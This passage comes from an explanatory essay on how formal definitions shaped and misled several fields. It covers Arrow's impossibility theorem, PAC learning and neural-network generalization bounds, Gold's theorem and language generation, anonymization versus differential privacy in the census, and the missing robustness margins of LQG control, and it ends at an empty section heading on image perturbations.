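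The study of collective choice did narrow, but mainly because Robbins had persuaded economists to give up comparing welfare between people more than a decade before Arrow's theorem. Arrow's precision made it possible to see how much they had given up. To restore these comparisons, Sen needed only to replace the rankings in Arrow's framework with utility functions and specify which comparisons were meaningful. His later work on measuring poverty and inequality built on this. The theorem's fame probably did discourage some economists from working on welfare before Sen's extension.

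Arrow meant to exclude strengths of preference, but by allowing only rankings he also accidentally excluded grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible". Ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a voting method based on this idea in 2007, and Arrow acknowledged in 2012 that his theorem had not covered this possibility. The method depends on voters meaning roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ in any way at all, grades provide no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies.

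### What the framework made possible

Arrow had assumed that people report their rankings honestly. In the Borda example above, the first voter could get A elected by falsely ranking B last. When critics raised this problem, Borda reportedly answered that his method was for honest people. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the problem is general. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from the voters' rankings, and at least three candidates could win under it. Then either one voter is a dictator, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. Arrow called Gibbard's work "a bombshell" and was surprised that the proof involved essentially the same issues as his own.

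Other researchers applied the framework to beliefs. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict each other. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem for such cases, and the field of judgment aggregation grew from that result. Philosophers have also used Arrow's framework to study how scientists weigh simplicity against accuracy, and AI researchers have applied it to training models on the preferences of people who disagree.

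Computational social choice also considers how long a computation takes, which Turing's definition left out. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that finding the winner under a voting method proposed by Charles Dodgson is at least as hard as many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. They also found a voting rule under which it is similarly hard to work out how to gain by voting dishonestly. This is weak protection, because the result covers only the worst case and manipulation may still be easy in most elections.

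### Does the theorem undermine democracy?

The political scientist William Riker thought Arrow's theorem had destroyed the idea that governments should carry out the will of the people, a view he called populism and attacked in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he counted any democratic system as liberal if it doesn't treat that will as sacred. Riker argued that if majority preferences form a cycle, there is no popular will to carry out, and the result depends on who controls the order of voting. If different voting methods pick different winners from the same preferences, he saw no reason to regard any one of them as the people's choice.

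Riker gave historical examples of cycles, including one in the US Congress in 1846 over whether to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico. Legislators don't submit full rankings, so he had to infer them. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie went through the examples and argued that more plausible rankings produced no cycle. Don Herzog, quoted on Cambridge University Press's page for the book, found Mackie's reply to Riker's most famous example "devastating", while Hinich (2005) thought Mackie's interpretations "excessively argumentative" in a review of the book.

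Elections in which voters rank the candidates provide better evidence, because we can check directly for a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. If there is one, there is no cycle at the top. *BallotRank* (2026) reports Condorcet winners in 536 of 538 ranked-ballot elections in the United States and 1,056 of 1,070 council elections in Scotland. Cycles are rarer than they would be by chance. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) calculates that with three candidates and many voters, there would be no Condorcet winner one time in 16 if every division of the voters among the six possible rankings were equally likely.

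Outside public elections, the pattern is weaker. Only 74% of the 22,309 online polls in *BallotRank* had a Condorcet winner, though some of the rest may have been ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a mixture that includes sports results, with each race treated as a voter. In that mixture, 86% of elections had a clear Condorcet winner, and another 8% had a candidate who beat or tied every rival. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37% and 28%.

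So Mackie seems to be right that cycles are rare when people elect candidates. This doesn't fully answer Riker, because legislators can draft new proposals, and when they are dividing money, someone can nearly always find a division that a majority prefers to the current one. The choice of voting method can also matter when there is no cycle. *BallotRank* discusses two American elections in which the Condorcet winner lost under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

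### Weakening independence

When Kelly asked Arrow in 1986 which problem he would most like to see solved, Arrow chose finding a weaker form of independence. The biblical judgement of Solomon, an example that Pearce credits to Piotr Dworczak, shows why one might want a weaker condition. Two women claim a baby, and each most wants to have it herself. Solomon asks what they think of cutting it in half, and gives it to the woman who would rather let her rival have it than have it killed. Under independence, he cannot use this information, because neither woman's preference between the two real options depends on it.

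Maskin thinks the best argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. He gives a simplified version of the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Under plurality rule, where the candidate ranked first by the most voters wins, Trump wins even though 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Kasich first, Kasich would have won. No voter's preference between Trump and Kasich would have changed, so Arrow's independence condition rules out plurality rule.

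Maskin proposes that the social ranking of x and y may also depend on how many alternatives each person ranks between them. His condition still rules out the method that elected Trump, because Rubio's supporters don't rank Rubio between the other two in either case. But it lets a rule take some account of how strongly people feel. If we know nothing else about the alternatives, learning that someone ranks z between x and y is a reason to expect a larger gap between x and y. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that meets his condition along with several others that most voting methods satisfy, such as treating all voters and all candidates equally. His proof assumed an infinite population. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extended the result to finite ones.

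The number of alternatives a voter ranks between x and y can be a poor guide to the strength of the voter's preference. Maskin gives an example in which 45% of voters rank the candidates x, z, y and the other 55% rank them y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x beats y by 245 points to 210 per hundred voters. If everyone had ranked z last, y would have won by 255 to 245. Maskin takes the first group's placing of z between x and y as a sign that x's supporters care more about the result. But every voter ranks z just below x, so z could equally be a second candidate whom x's party nominated to help x win.

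## Has PAC learning explained how machines learn?

Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every combination of preferences, however rare. PAC learning, the best-known mathematical definition of machine learning, is similarly strict, because a learner has to succeed whatever the distribution of the data. This strictness helped produce a very useful algorithm, but it also left researchers with bounds that couldn't explain why large neural networks work.

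In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant set out to do for learning what Turing had done for calculation. He used "learning" to mean acquiring a program for a task without someone writing it.

### Probably approximately correct

Suppose we want a rule for recognizing edible mushrooms. Each mushroom has or lacks each of 20 features, and is edible exactly when it has all the features on some unknown list. Someone picks mushrooms at random and tells us which are edible. We can't be certain of finding a good rule, because the sample might be unrepresentative. We also can't expect a perfect rule, because we may never see the rarest kinds. Valiant therefore asked for a rule that is probably approximately correct, which later researchers shortened to PAC.

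In the version that became standard, a class of rules is PAC learnable if some algorithm finds a rule satisfying

P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every correct rule in the class, every distribution of examples, and every ε and δ above zero. The error is the chance of a mistake on a new example from the same distribution. The algorithm must also run in polynomial time.

The mushroom rules are PAC learnable. We start with all 20 features on the list and cross off any that an edible example lacks. This never removes a feature that the true rule requires, so our rule never approves a poisonous mushroom, though it may reject some edible ones.

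The guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Valiant welcomed this limit because he thought that a rule's behaviour on unnatural inputs was irrelevant, and that thought experiments about such cases might be meaningless. But developers often have to consider unfamiliar inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other inputs.

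### How many examples are enough?

If the class contains N rules and one of them is correct, we can work out how many examples we need:

1. Call a rule bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule gets m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets every example right is at most N·e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ if m ≥ (ln N + ln 1/δ) / ε.

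Twenty features allow about a million different lists. For a million rules, 5% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives (13.82 + 4.61) / 0.05, so 369 examples are enough. The number of rules has little effect, since a trillion rules would require only about 276 more examples. Whether some rule fits perfectly matters more. If none does, we need about 3,800 examples to be confident that every rule's error rate on the examples is within 5 percentage points of its true error rate.

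Many classes contain infinitely many rules, such as all the ways of dividing a plane with a straight line. By 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, had found a way to handle such classes. They counted the ways the rules can label a set of points, rather than the rules themselves. A straight line can separate three points into two groups in any way we like, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. No set of four points allows this. If the four points form a square, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way, so for straight lines it is 3.

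The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in the 1980s that, if we ignore computing time, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This is a task theorem like Shannon's, because it shows that the VC dimension determines whether learning is possible. But the task requires the learner to succeed on any distribution, including the worst one.

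Limited computing time restricts learning much further. Someone with the key to a good cipher can compute it easily, but an eavesdropper can't learn to imitate it from examples, so some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn. Valiant cited a proof by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali that, if factoring large numbers is hard, no fast algorithm can learn every function that a moderately large circuit can compute. The same limit applies to training neural networks, since they can imitate such circuits. Training still usually works on the problems people care about, much as the simplex method usually avoids its worst cases.

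### Turning weak learners into strong ones

In 1988, Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether a learner that does only slightly better than guessing, on every distribution, can always be turned into one that is as accurate as we like. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. His method combines three rules:

1. Train the first rule on ordinary examples.
2. Train the second on a mixture of examples chosen so that the first rule gets exactly half of them right. The second rule then has to find something that the first one missed.
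3. Train the third on examples where the first two disagree.
4. Classify new cases by majority vote.

If each rule has error e on the examples it was trained for, the vote has error at most 3e² − 2e³. Three rules with 40% error therefore give a vote with at most 35.2% error. We can then combine three such votes in the same way, and after five levels of voting the error is below 3%.

Schapire's proof relies on the requirement that learners succeed on every distribution. Steps 2 and 3 change the distribution of examples, and a learner that worked only on the original distribution might fail on the new ones.

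Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced a more practical version called AdaBoost in 1995. After each round, it gives more weight to the training examples that the latest rule got wrong. The final vote gives more accurate rules more say. If every rule is right on at least ½ + γ of the weighted examples, the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong after T rounds is at most

e^(−2γ²T)

If each rule is right 60% of the time and there are 1,000 training examples, the vote classifies every example correctly within 346 rounds. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost to combine simple comparisons of brightness between rectangles into a face detector fast enough for live video. People still widely use related methods for data in tables.

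AdaBoost also gave an early sign that VC dimension did not capture everything that affects how well a learner does on new examples. Adding rules to the vote raises the VC dimension, so the bounds suggested that AdaBoost would fit the training examples too closely if run for many rounds, and do worse on new ones. Experimenters found instead that the error on new examples often kept falling after the error on the training examples had reached zero. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues proposed that this happens because extra rounds tend to increase the margin by which the correct answer wins the vote. They proved a bound that depends on these margins instead of the number of rules.

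### Networks that can memorize anything

In a 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, the networks still learned to reproduce every label. Random labels contain no pattern, so the networks must have memorized them. With the correct labels, networks of the same kind also recognized new pictures well.

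If a class of networks can fit any labels for 50,000 pictures, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, and the resulting bound on the error is above 100%. The bound is also the same whether the labels are real or random, so it can't explain why the networks generalize only when the labels are real.

The usual bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that with enough examples, the error on those examples is close to the true error for every rule in the class at once. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that this approach can fail even if we consider only the networks that training actually produces. In one of their examples, a network learns to tell which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lies on. It does well on new points, but if we move each training point straight across to the other sphere and change its label to match, the network gets nearly all of them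 wrong.

The moved points are as typical a sample as the original ones. So for almost any sample, training on some other typical sample could have produced a network that is accurate in general but fails on this one. A bound that covers all such networks has to allow for a gap of nearly 100% between the error on a sample and the true error. Jeffrey Negrea and colleagues replied in 2020 that we can sometimes apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the network, then bound the difference between the two.

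### Compression bounds

We can also avoid treating all rules equally. Before seeing the data, we give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

where n is the number of examples. Rules with more weight get a tighter bound. If we give more weight to rules that we can describe in fewer bits, the bound depends on how far we can compress the trained network, however many other networks we might have ended up with.

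For example, suppose we can compress a network trained on 50,000 pictures to about 700 bytes. At 95% confidence, its true error is then at most 20 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorized random labels can't normally be compressed this far, because storing 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. At that size, the bound allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points between true and training error. So unlike a VC bound, this bound distinguishes real labels from random ones.

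PAC-Bayes bounds save more bits because they apply to a network picked at random from a group of similar ones, so we don't have to specify one exactly. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues argue that compression alone can explain many aspects of how networks generalize. Using some of the training data to choose the weights, they proved an error of at most 16.6% on Zhang's set of pictures for a network with millions of parameters. Without using the data this way, their bound for networks trained only on these pictures was about 58%, compared with 90% for guessing.

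Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that understanding neural networks never required a new theory of generalization. He notes that bounds of this kind are decades old and that simpler models behave the same way. For example, suppose we fit data with a polynomial of very high degree but penalize the higher powers more heavily. The result is close to a line when the points lie on one, yet the polynomial can still pass through every point when the data are pure noise. A preference for simple solutions prevents overfitting, however large the class of possible solutions is.

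Researchers have extended these bounds to language models by limiting how badly a model can be expected to predict text it hasn't seen. Wilson reports meaningful bounds for models with billions of parameters, and some recent bounds get tighter as models get larger. But the bounds apply to text from the same source as the training data, not to whatever people later ask a model to do.

The theory probably misled people about large models. Wilson quotes a well-known textbook's warning that a model with no training error will typically generalize poorly. The VC theorem is true, but it is about the worst-case distribution, and many people treated it as advice about ordinary data. Some statisticians, though, were routinely fitting models with more parameters than data points by the mid-1990s.

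Wilson makes a good case that the old theory can certify that large networks generalize, but such a certificate doesn't fully explain why they do. We can compute a compression bound only after training. By then, testing a network on 10,000 new pictures is much more informative, because it bounds the error to within about 1.2 percentage points of the test result at the same confidence.

The main open question in 2026 is why training produces networks that compress so well. Wilson suggests that real data mostly have simple structure, and that networks with simple solutions greatly outnumber those that overfit. In one experiment that supports this, researchers drew networks' parameters at random until the networks fitted the training data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way. Larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward simple solutions, and Wilson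 calls the reason "a fascinating open question".

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold had formalized a different kind of learning in 1967. In his model, a learner receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each one. The sentences can come in any order, as long as every sentence in the language eventually appears. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite time, it always makes the same correct guess, whether or not it can detect that it has reached that point.

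According to *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004), Gold's main result is that no learner can identify every language in a class from sentences alone if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. We can see why from languages whose only word is "ha". In language 1, the only sentence is "ha". Language 2 adds "ha ha", language 3 adds "ha ha ha", and so on. In the unlimited language, a sentence can have any number of ha's.

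To fool a learner, we repeat "ha" until it guesses language 1, then add "ha ha" until it guesses language 2, and so on. If the learner keeps changing its guess forever, it has heard the unlimited language without settling on it. If it gets stuck, we keep using sentences from the language it has failed to guess. A cautious learner fails because it never guesses the unlimited language. Gold pointed out that a learner that guesses it too early may never discover the mistake, because every sentence from a smaller language also belongs to the unlimited one.

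The result changes if someone also tells the learner which strings of words are not sentences. The learner can then go through a list of grammars and reject each one that conflicts with the evidence. This works for a very large class of languages, but it is extremely slow. Pinker (1979) calculates in *Formal models of language learning* that even very simple grammars with seven words and seven grammatical categories number more than 10¹⁰⁰.

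### Does the theorem show that grammar is innate?

Parents seldom correct their children's grammar, and a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found no difference in how parents responded to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. So children seem to learn to speak under the conditions in which Gold's learners fail. One possible explanation is that children consider only certain kinds of languages, and that this restriction is innate. Pinker described this as "at least a weak form of nativism", and also discussed other explanations.

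Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, reports that the theorem had a "chilling effect" on psychologists, and that both sides often misunderstood it. Some wrongly took it to mean that a language with complicated grammar is unlearnable. Any single language is trivially learnable in Gold's sense, by a learner that always guesses that language. The difficulty of learning a class of languages comes from how they overlap.

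Others objected that children could treat the absence of a construction as evidence against it. Johnson answers that the theorem covers every possible learner, including those that do this. An adversary can withhold a sentence until the learner has rejected it, but parents do not choose their sentences to mislead their children. In 1969, James Horning showed that if a grammar produces sentences with fixed probabilities, a learner with suitable prior probabilities for the grammars can identify the most probable one from sentences alone. The absence of a construction is then informative, because the learner knows roughly how often to expect it.

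Johnson's main objection is that Gold's kind of learning differs from what children do. Gold required learners to succeed in every possible environment, but set no time limit. Children need to succeed only in normal environments, and can end up with a slightly different language from their parents', but they have only a few years to learn it. By one estimate, they hear about 4.3 million sentences in that time. So a learner that can meet Gold's criterion can't necessarily learn as children do, and vice versa.

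This seems to defeat the argument from Gold's theorem to innate grammar. Even if children need some restriction, the theorem doesn't show that it is innate or specific to language. The debate over innateness continues on other grounds. Dupre explains in *Innateness and Language* that both sides now accept a good deal of innate structure but disagree about whether any of it is specific to language. The main argument for such structure is that adults know things about their language that they couldn't have learned from what they heard as children.

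### Generating without identifying

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting but changed the task. Their learner has to produce sentences it hasn't heard before, instead of naming the language. After some finite time, every sentence it produces must belong to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for any list of infinite languages, even an infinitely long list.

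Suppose each "language" is a set of evenly spaced integers. Some sets start at a particular number and continue upward forever, while others extend forever in both directions. Gold's argument shows that no learner can always identify the right set. But after seeing 10 and 16, a learner can safely name 22, 28, 34 and so on, because the spacing must divide 6.

Most lists don't allow such a simple method. It might seem enough to use the first language on the list that fits the sentences heard so far. But if that language contains the true one and more besides, the learner will never find out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method deals with this as follows:

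1. After hearing t sentences, look at the first t languages on the list and discard any that lack one of those sentences.
2. Call a remaining language critical if every remaining language before it contains all of its sentences.
3. Produce a new sentence from the last critical language.

If an earlier language doesn't contain all of the true language, the learner eventually receives a sentence that rules it out. Once all such languages are ruled out, the true language is critical from then on. Any later critical language is a subset of the true one, so the sentences the learner generates are correct, although it never detects that it has reached this point.

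The drawback is that the learner may use a smaller and smaller part of the language. A generator for English could meet the criterion by producing only "it rained", "it rained and rained", "it rained and rained and rained" and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a trained model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They compare their learner's early errors, made while it still uses too large a language, to a language model's hallucinations. Their theorem also doesn't limit how many sentences the learner must hear first, so it explains little about how language models learn so much from the text they have.

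Earlier work left open whether a generator has to give up variety to be correct. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that it usually does, for a large family of models. If we require the generator to cover the whole language, generation is possible only where identification is possible, so Gold's impossibility result applies again. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) shows what happens under several weaker requirements.

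Other researchers have studied how fast a generator can succeed. For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that a fixed number of different sentences is enough, whichever language is the true one. Identification has no such guarantee. If the true language contains all strings and another on the list contains only those of even length, an adversary can present even-length strings for as long as they like. For infinite lists, Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju proved in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that a generator can succeed after a number of different sentences that depends on the language but not on the order of the sentences. However, a generator can't do this if it can only check whether particular strings belong to particular languages on the list. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies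 generators that can't remember every sentence they have seen.

In 2025, Amin Karbasi and colleagues asked when a detector can learn to recognize a language model's hallucinations. They proved that learning from correct statements alone is as hard as identifying a language, and therefore usually impossible. If experts also label some statements as false, learning to detect hallucinations becomes possible for any list of languages.

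## What happened when a field's working definition proved wrong?

Researchers still use all five formalizations discussed so far, despite their limits. Other fields have found that a working definition missed what people wanted from it. Data privacy researchers and control engineers replaced theirs. Researchers who study image classifiers found similar faults in theirs but have not agreed on a replacement. Development economists lost a good idea for decades because their standard model of an economy could not represent it.

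### Anonymous medical records

In the mid-1990s, the agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members. It removed the names and believed this made the records anonymous, but they still included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details next to each voter's name. Six voters shared the birth date of Governor William Weld. Three of the six were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could identify his medical record.

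In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) estimated that these three details were probably enough to single out 87% of Americans, and proposed a definition of safe data. The publisher of a table first lists the quasi-identifiers, the details that people could also find elsewhere. The table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears at least k times. To achieve this, the publisher makes the details vaguer, for example by giving an age range instead of a birth date.

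Weld was an unusually easy target. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, notes that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. He calculates that, without other evidence, the match would have had about a 62% chance of being right. But Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported which hospital he went to, when, and with what diagnosis. Barth-Jones concludes that most patients were at much less risk. That seems right, but the newspaper reports also show a weakness in k-anonymity, which requires the publisher to guess in advance what other people may know about a patient. In Weld's case, that included his diagnosis.

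Problems arise even if the publisher lists the right quasi-identifiers. Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, give the example of a hospital that publishes a table with three groups of four patients:

| ZIP code | Age | Conditions of the four patients |
|---|---|---|
| 130xx | Under 30 | Heart disease (2), viral infection (2) |
| 1485x | 40 or over | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
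| 130xx | 30 to 39 | Cancer (4) |

Alice knows that her neighbour Bob is 31, lives in ZIP code 13053 and was recently a patient there. Bob must be in the last group, where everyone has cancer, so Alice learns that he has it too. Such groups needn't be rare. Suppose a table of 60,000 people is divided into groups of five, and each person has one of three equally common conditions. If the conditions are unrelated to the quasi-identifiers, everyone will have the same condition in about 148 groups, which exposes about 740 people.

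Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore required every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive detail, a condition they called ℓ-diversity. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) showed that this was neither necessary nor sufficient to protect privacy. Suppose 1% of the people in a table have tested positive for a virus. A group in which everyone tested negative fails the requirement, although few people would mind others knowing they had tested negative. A group of 25 positives and 25 negatives passes, yet it raises each member's apparent chance of infection from 1% to 50%. Li and colleagues proposed instead that the mix of values in each group be within some distance t of the mix in the whole table.

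*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) described a new attack that worked against all three definitions. In its example, two hospitals publish separate tables, and an employer knows a patient's age and ZIP code and that she visited both hospitals. She could be any of four people in the first table and any of six in the second, but AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups. In experiments on census data, the same method also worked against tables that satisfied ℓ-diversity or t-closeness. Ganta and colleagues did not call this a flaw, because nobody had designed these schemes for separate releases. But a hospital can't know what every other organization will publish about its patients.

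### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, took a different approach, which they had first presented in 2006. They add random noise to the answers that a database gives, and they treat privacy as a property of the procedure that produces the answers. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and y that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

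P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(y) ∈ S)

If ε is small, every result is almost as likely without your record as with it. Like semantic security in cryptography, the definition compares what someone learns from the results with what they could have learned anyway. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer may charge a smoker more. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record, so under this definition it has not violated the smoker's privacy.

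Survey researchers were already using a method that meets the definition. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever shoplifted. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A random answer is true half the time, so each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4. We can then compare how often shoplifters and other people answer "yes":

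(3/4) / (1/4) = 3 = e^ε

The ratio for "no" is the same, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" can at most triple the odds that someone is a shoplifter. If you thought there was a 1% chance that Dana had shoplifted, her "yes" should raise it to about 3%. This limit holds whatever else you know about her, so the researchers don't have to guess what you know.

The survey is still useful. If a fraction p of people have shoplifted, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 35% answer "yes", p is about 20%. With 10,000 respondents, the coin tosses typically shift this estimate by a little under one percentage point. If people trust the researchers with their true answers, the researchers need much less noise, because they can add it to the total instead of to each answer. With the same ε, the published number of shoplifters would be wrong by only about one person on average.

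Differential privacy has lasted mainly because it composes, meaning that we can work out how much protection remains after several releases. Suppose two hospitals publish results with privacy parameters ε₁ and ε₂, each using its own random noise. The probability of seeing both results is the product of their separate probabilities. Removing one patient from both databases can therefore change it by at most a factor of

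e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

So the parameters add up. With k-anonymity, by contrast, groups of four and six left the patient in Ganta's example with no protection. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) also lists immunity to post-processing among the definition's main properties, meaning that no further calculation on the released results can weaken the guarantee.

The inequality requires that one person's record change the probability of any result by at most a small factor. Ganta and colleagues note that requiring a small absolute change instead fails completely. With a million people in the database, that version would allow the publisher to pick one person at random and release their whole record, because each person's chance of being picked is only one in a million.

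Composition also lets us calculate how much repeated releases weaken the guarantee. After ten surveys like the one about shoplifting, the guarantee allows someone's odds to change by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is hardly any protection. Dwork and Roth stress that every method has this kind of limit, because overly accurate answers to too many questions always destroy privacy.

### The 2020 US census

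US law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. In 2010, the Bureau protected them partly by swapping some households' records between areas. Its researchers later used the published 2010 tables to reconstruct a record for every resident. By matching these records with other data, they correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy for 2020. It published exact population totals for the states but added noise to most figures for smaller areas.

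Many users of the data objected. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that the reconstruction was much less alarming than it sounded, because many reconstructed records would have matched someone in the right block by chance. Christopher Kenny and colleagues examined a trial version of the data in 2021 and found that it tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas, and that the noise made it harder to draw voting districts with equal populations. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a federal court refused to block it.

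Some of this conflict comes from the definition itself. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26* points out that differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups by design, and that people often use census data to study them.

The Bureau made the final data more accurate by raising ε, to about 17 for the population figures used to draw voting districts. Since e¹⁷ is about 24 million, the formal guarantee would allow someone who gave a fact about you a one-in-a-million chance of being true to become 96% sure of it, so the theorem by itself offers little reassurance at this setting. The noise probably protects people much better than this, because the guarantee also covers attackers who already know everyone else's answers.

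Differential privacy allowed a more open argument about how much accuracy the Census Bureau should give up, though it did not settle the question. The Bureau had kept its swapping rate secret, so outsiders could not work out how much swapping had distorted the 2010 figures. With differential privacy, the Bureau could publish its whole method.

### Optimal control with no safety margin

A car's cruise control measures the speed and adjusts the engine to keep it steady. If the controller reacts too strongly, it can overshoot, overcorrect and make the speed swing more and more widely. Engineers in the first half of the twentieth century designed such controllers using graphs that showed the margin of safety, which is how far the real machine could differ from their model of it before becoming unstable.

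From around 1960, computers let engineers calculate an optimal controller instead. They described the machine with linear equations, assumed that random disturbances and measurement errors followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and minimized the average of a quadratic cost:

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here x is a list of numbers describing how far the machine is from where it should be, and u is a list of the control signals. The engineer chooses the matrices Q and R to weight accuracy and saving effort, respectively. The resulting linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller uses a filter to estimate x from noisy measurements, including the parts that nobody measures, and then computes u as if the estimate were exact.

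Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* explains why the method was popular. Engineers could automate it, it handled machines with many inputs and outputs, and it showed the best achievable performance. They used it for spacecraft and aircraft, for which good models often exist. An encouraging theorem also showed that if a controller measures all of x directly, the system stays stable when we halve the strength of the controller's signal or multiply it by any number above one.

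Engineers naturally wondered whether LQG controllers had a similar guarantee. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads in full: "There are none." John Doyle proved this with a machine that has only one control signal, one measurement and two numbers in x. Let m be the real effect of the control signal divided by its effect in the model, so m = 1 if the model is exact. The system can be stable only if

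m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

The number q is the weight on accuracy, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. If both equal 1, the system becomes unstable when the control signal is about 6% stronger than the model assumes. If both equal 10,000, an error of one part in 10,000 is enough. In Doyle's example, increasing these numbers therefore made the design more sensitive to errors. He added that engineers often increased them because they believed it had the opposite effect.

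LQG theory allows only for random disturbances that come from outside and don't depend on what the controller does. But if the model is wrong about the strength of the control signal, the error grows with the signal. The filter's estimate of the machine's state is then wrong, and the controller's response can make the next estimate worse.

Doyle advised engineers to test the margins of every design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which makes it less reliant on the model. In the 1980s, he and others developed robust control, which includes errors in the model in the statement of the problem. The engineer specifies how far the real machine's response might differ from the model's at each frequency, as a fraction w(ω). If a controller is stable for the model, it is stable for every machine within these limits exactly when

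|T(ω)| < 1/w(ω) at every frequency ω

where T(ω) is how strongly the controlled machine follows a command at that frequency. For example, if the model could be wrong by 50% at some frequency, T has to stay below 2 there. This is a task theorem like Shannon's. It took until 1989 for Doyle and colleagues to publish a method for designing such controllers that was about as easy to use as LQG.

A controller that has to be safe for many possible machines usually performs worse on the modeled one, and someone still has to choose the limits, w(ω), on how far the real machine can differ from the model. If the real machine falls outside those limits, the theorem guarantees nothing. Engineers still use LQG, but they check its stability margins. The original definition did harm mainly by leaving out model error, which older methods had handled routinely.

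### Small changes to images

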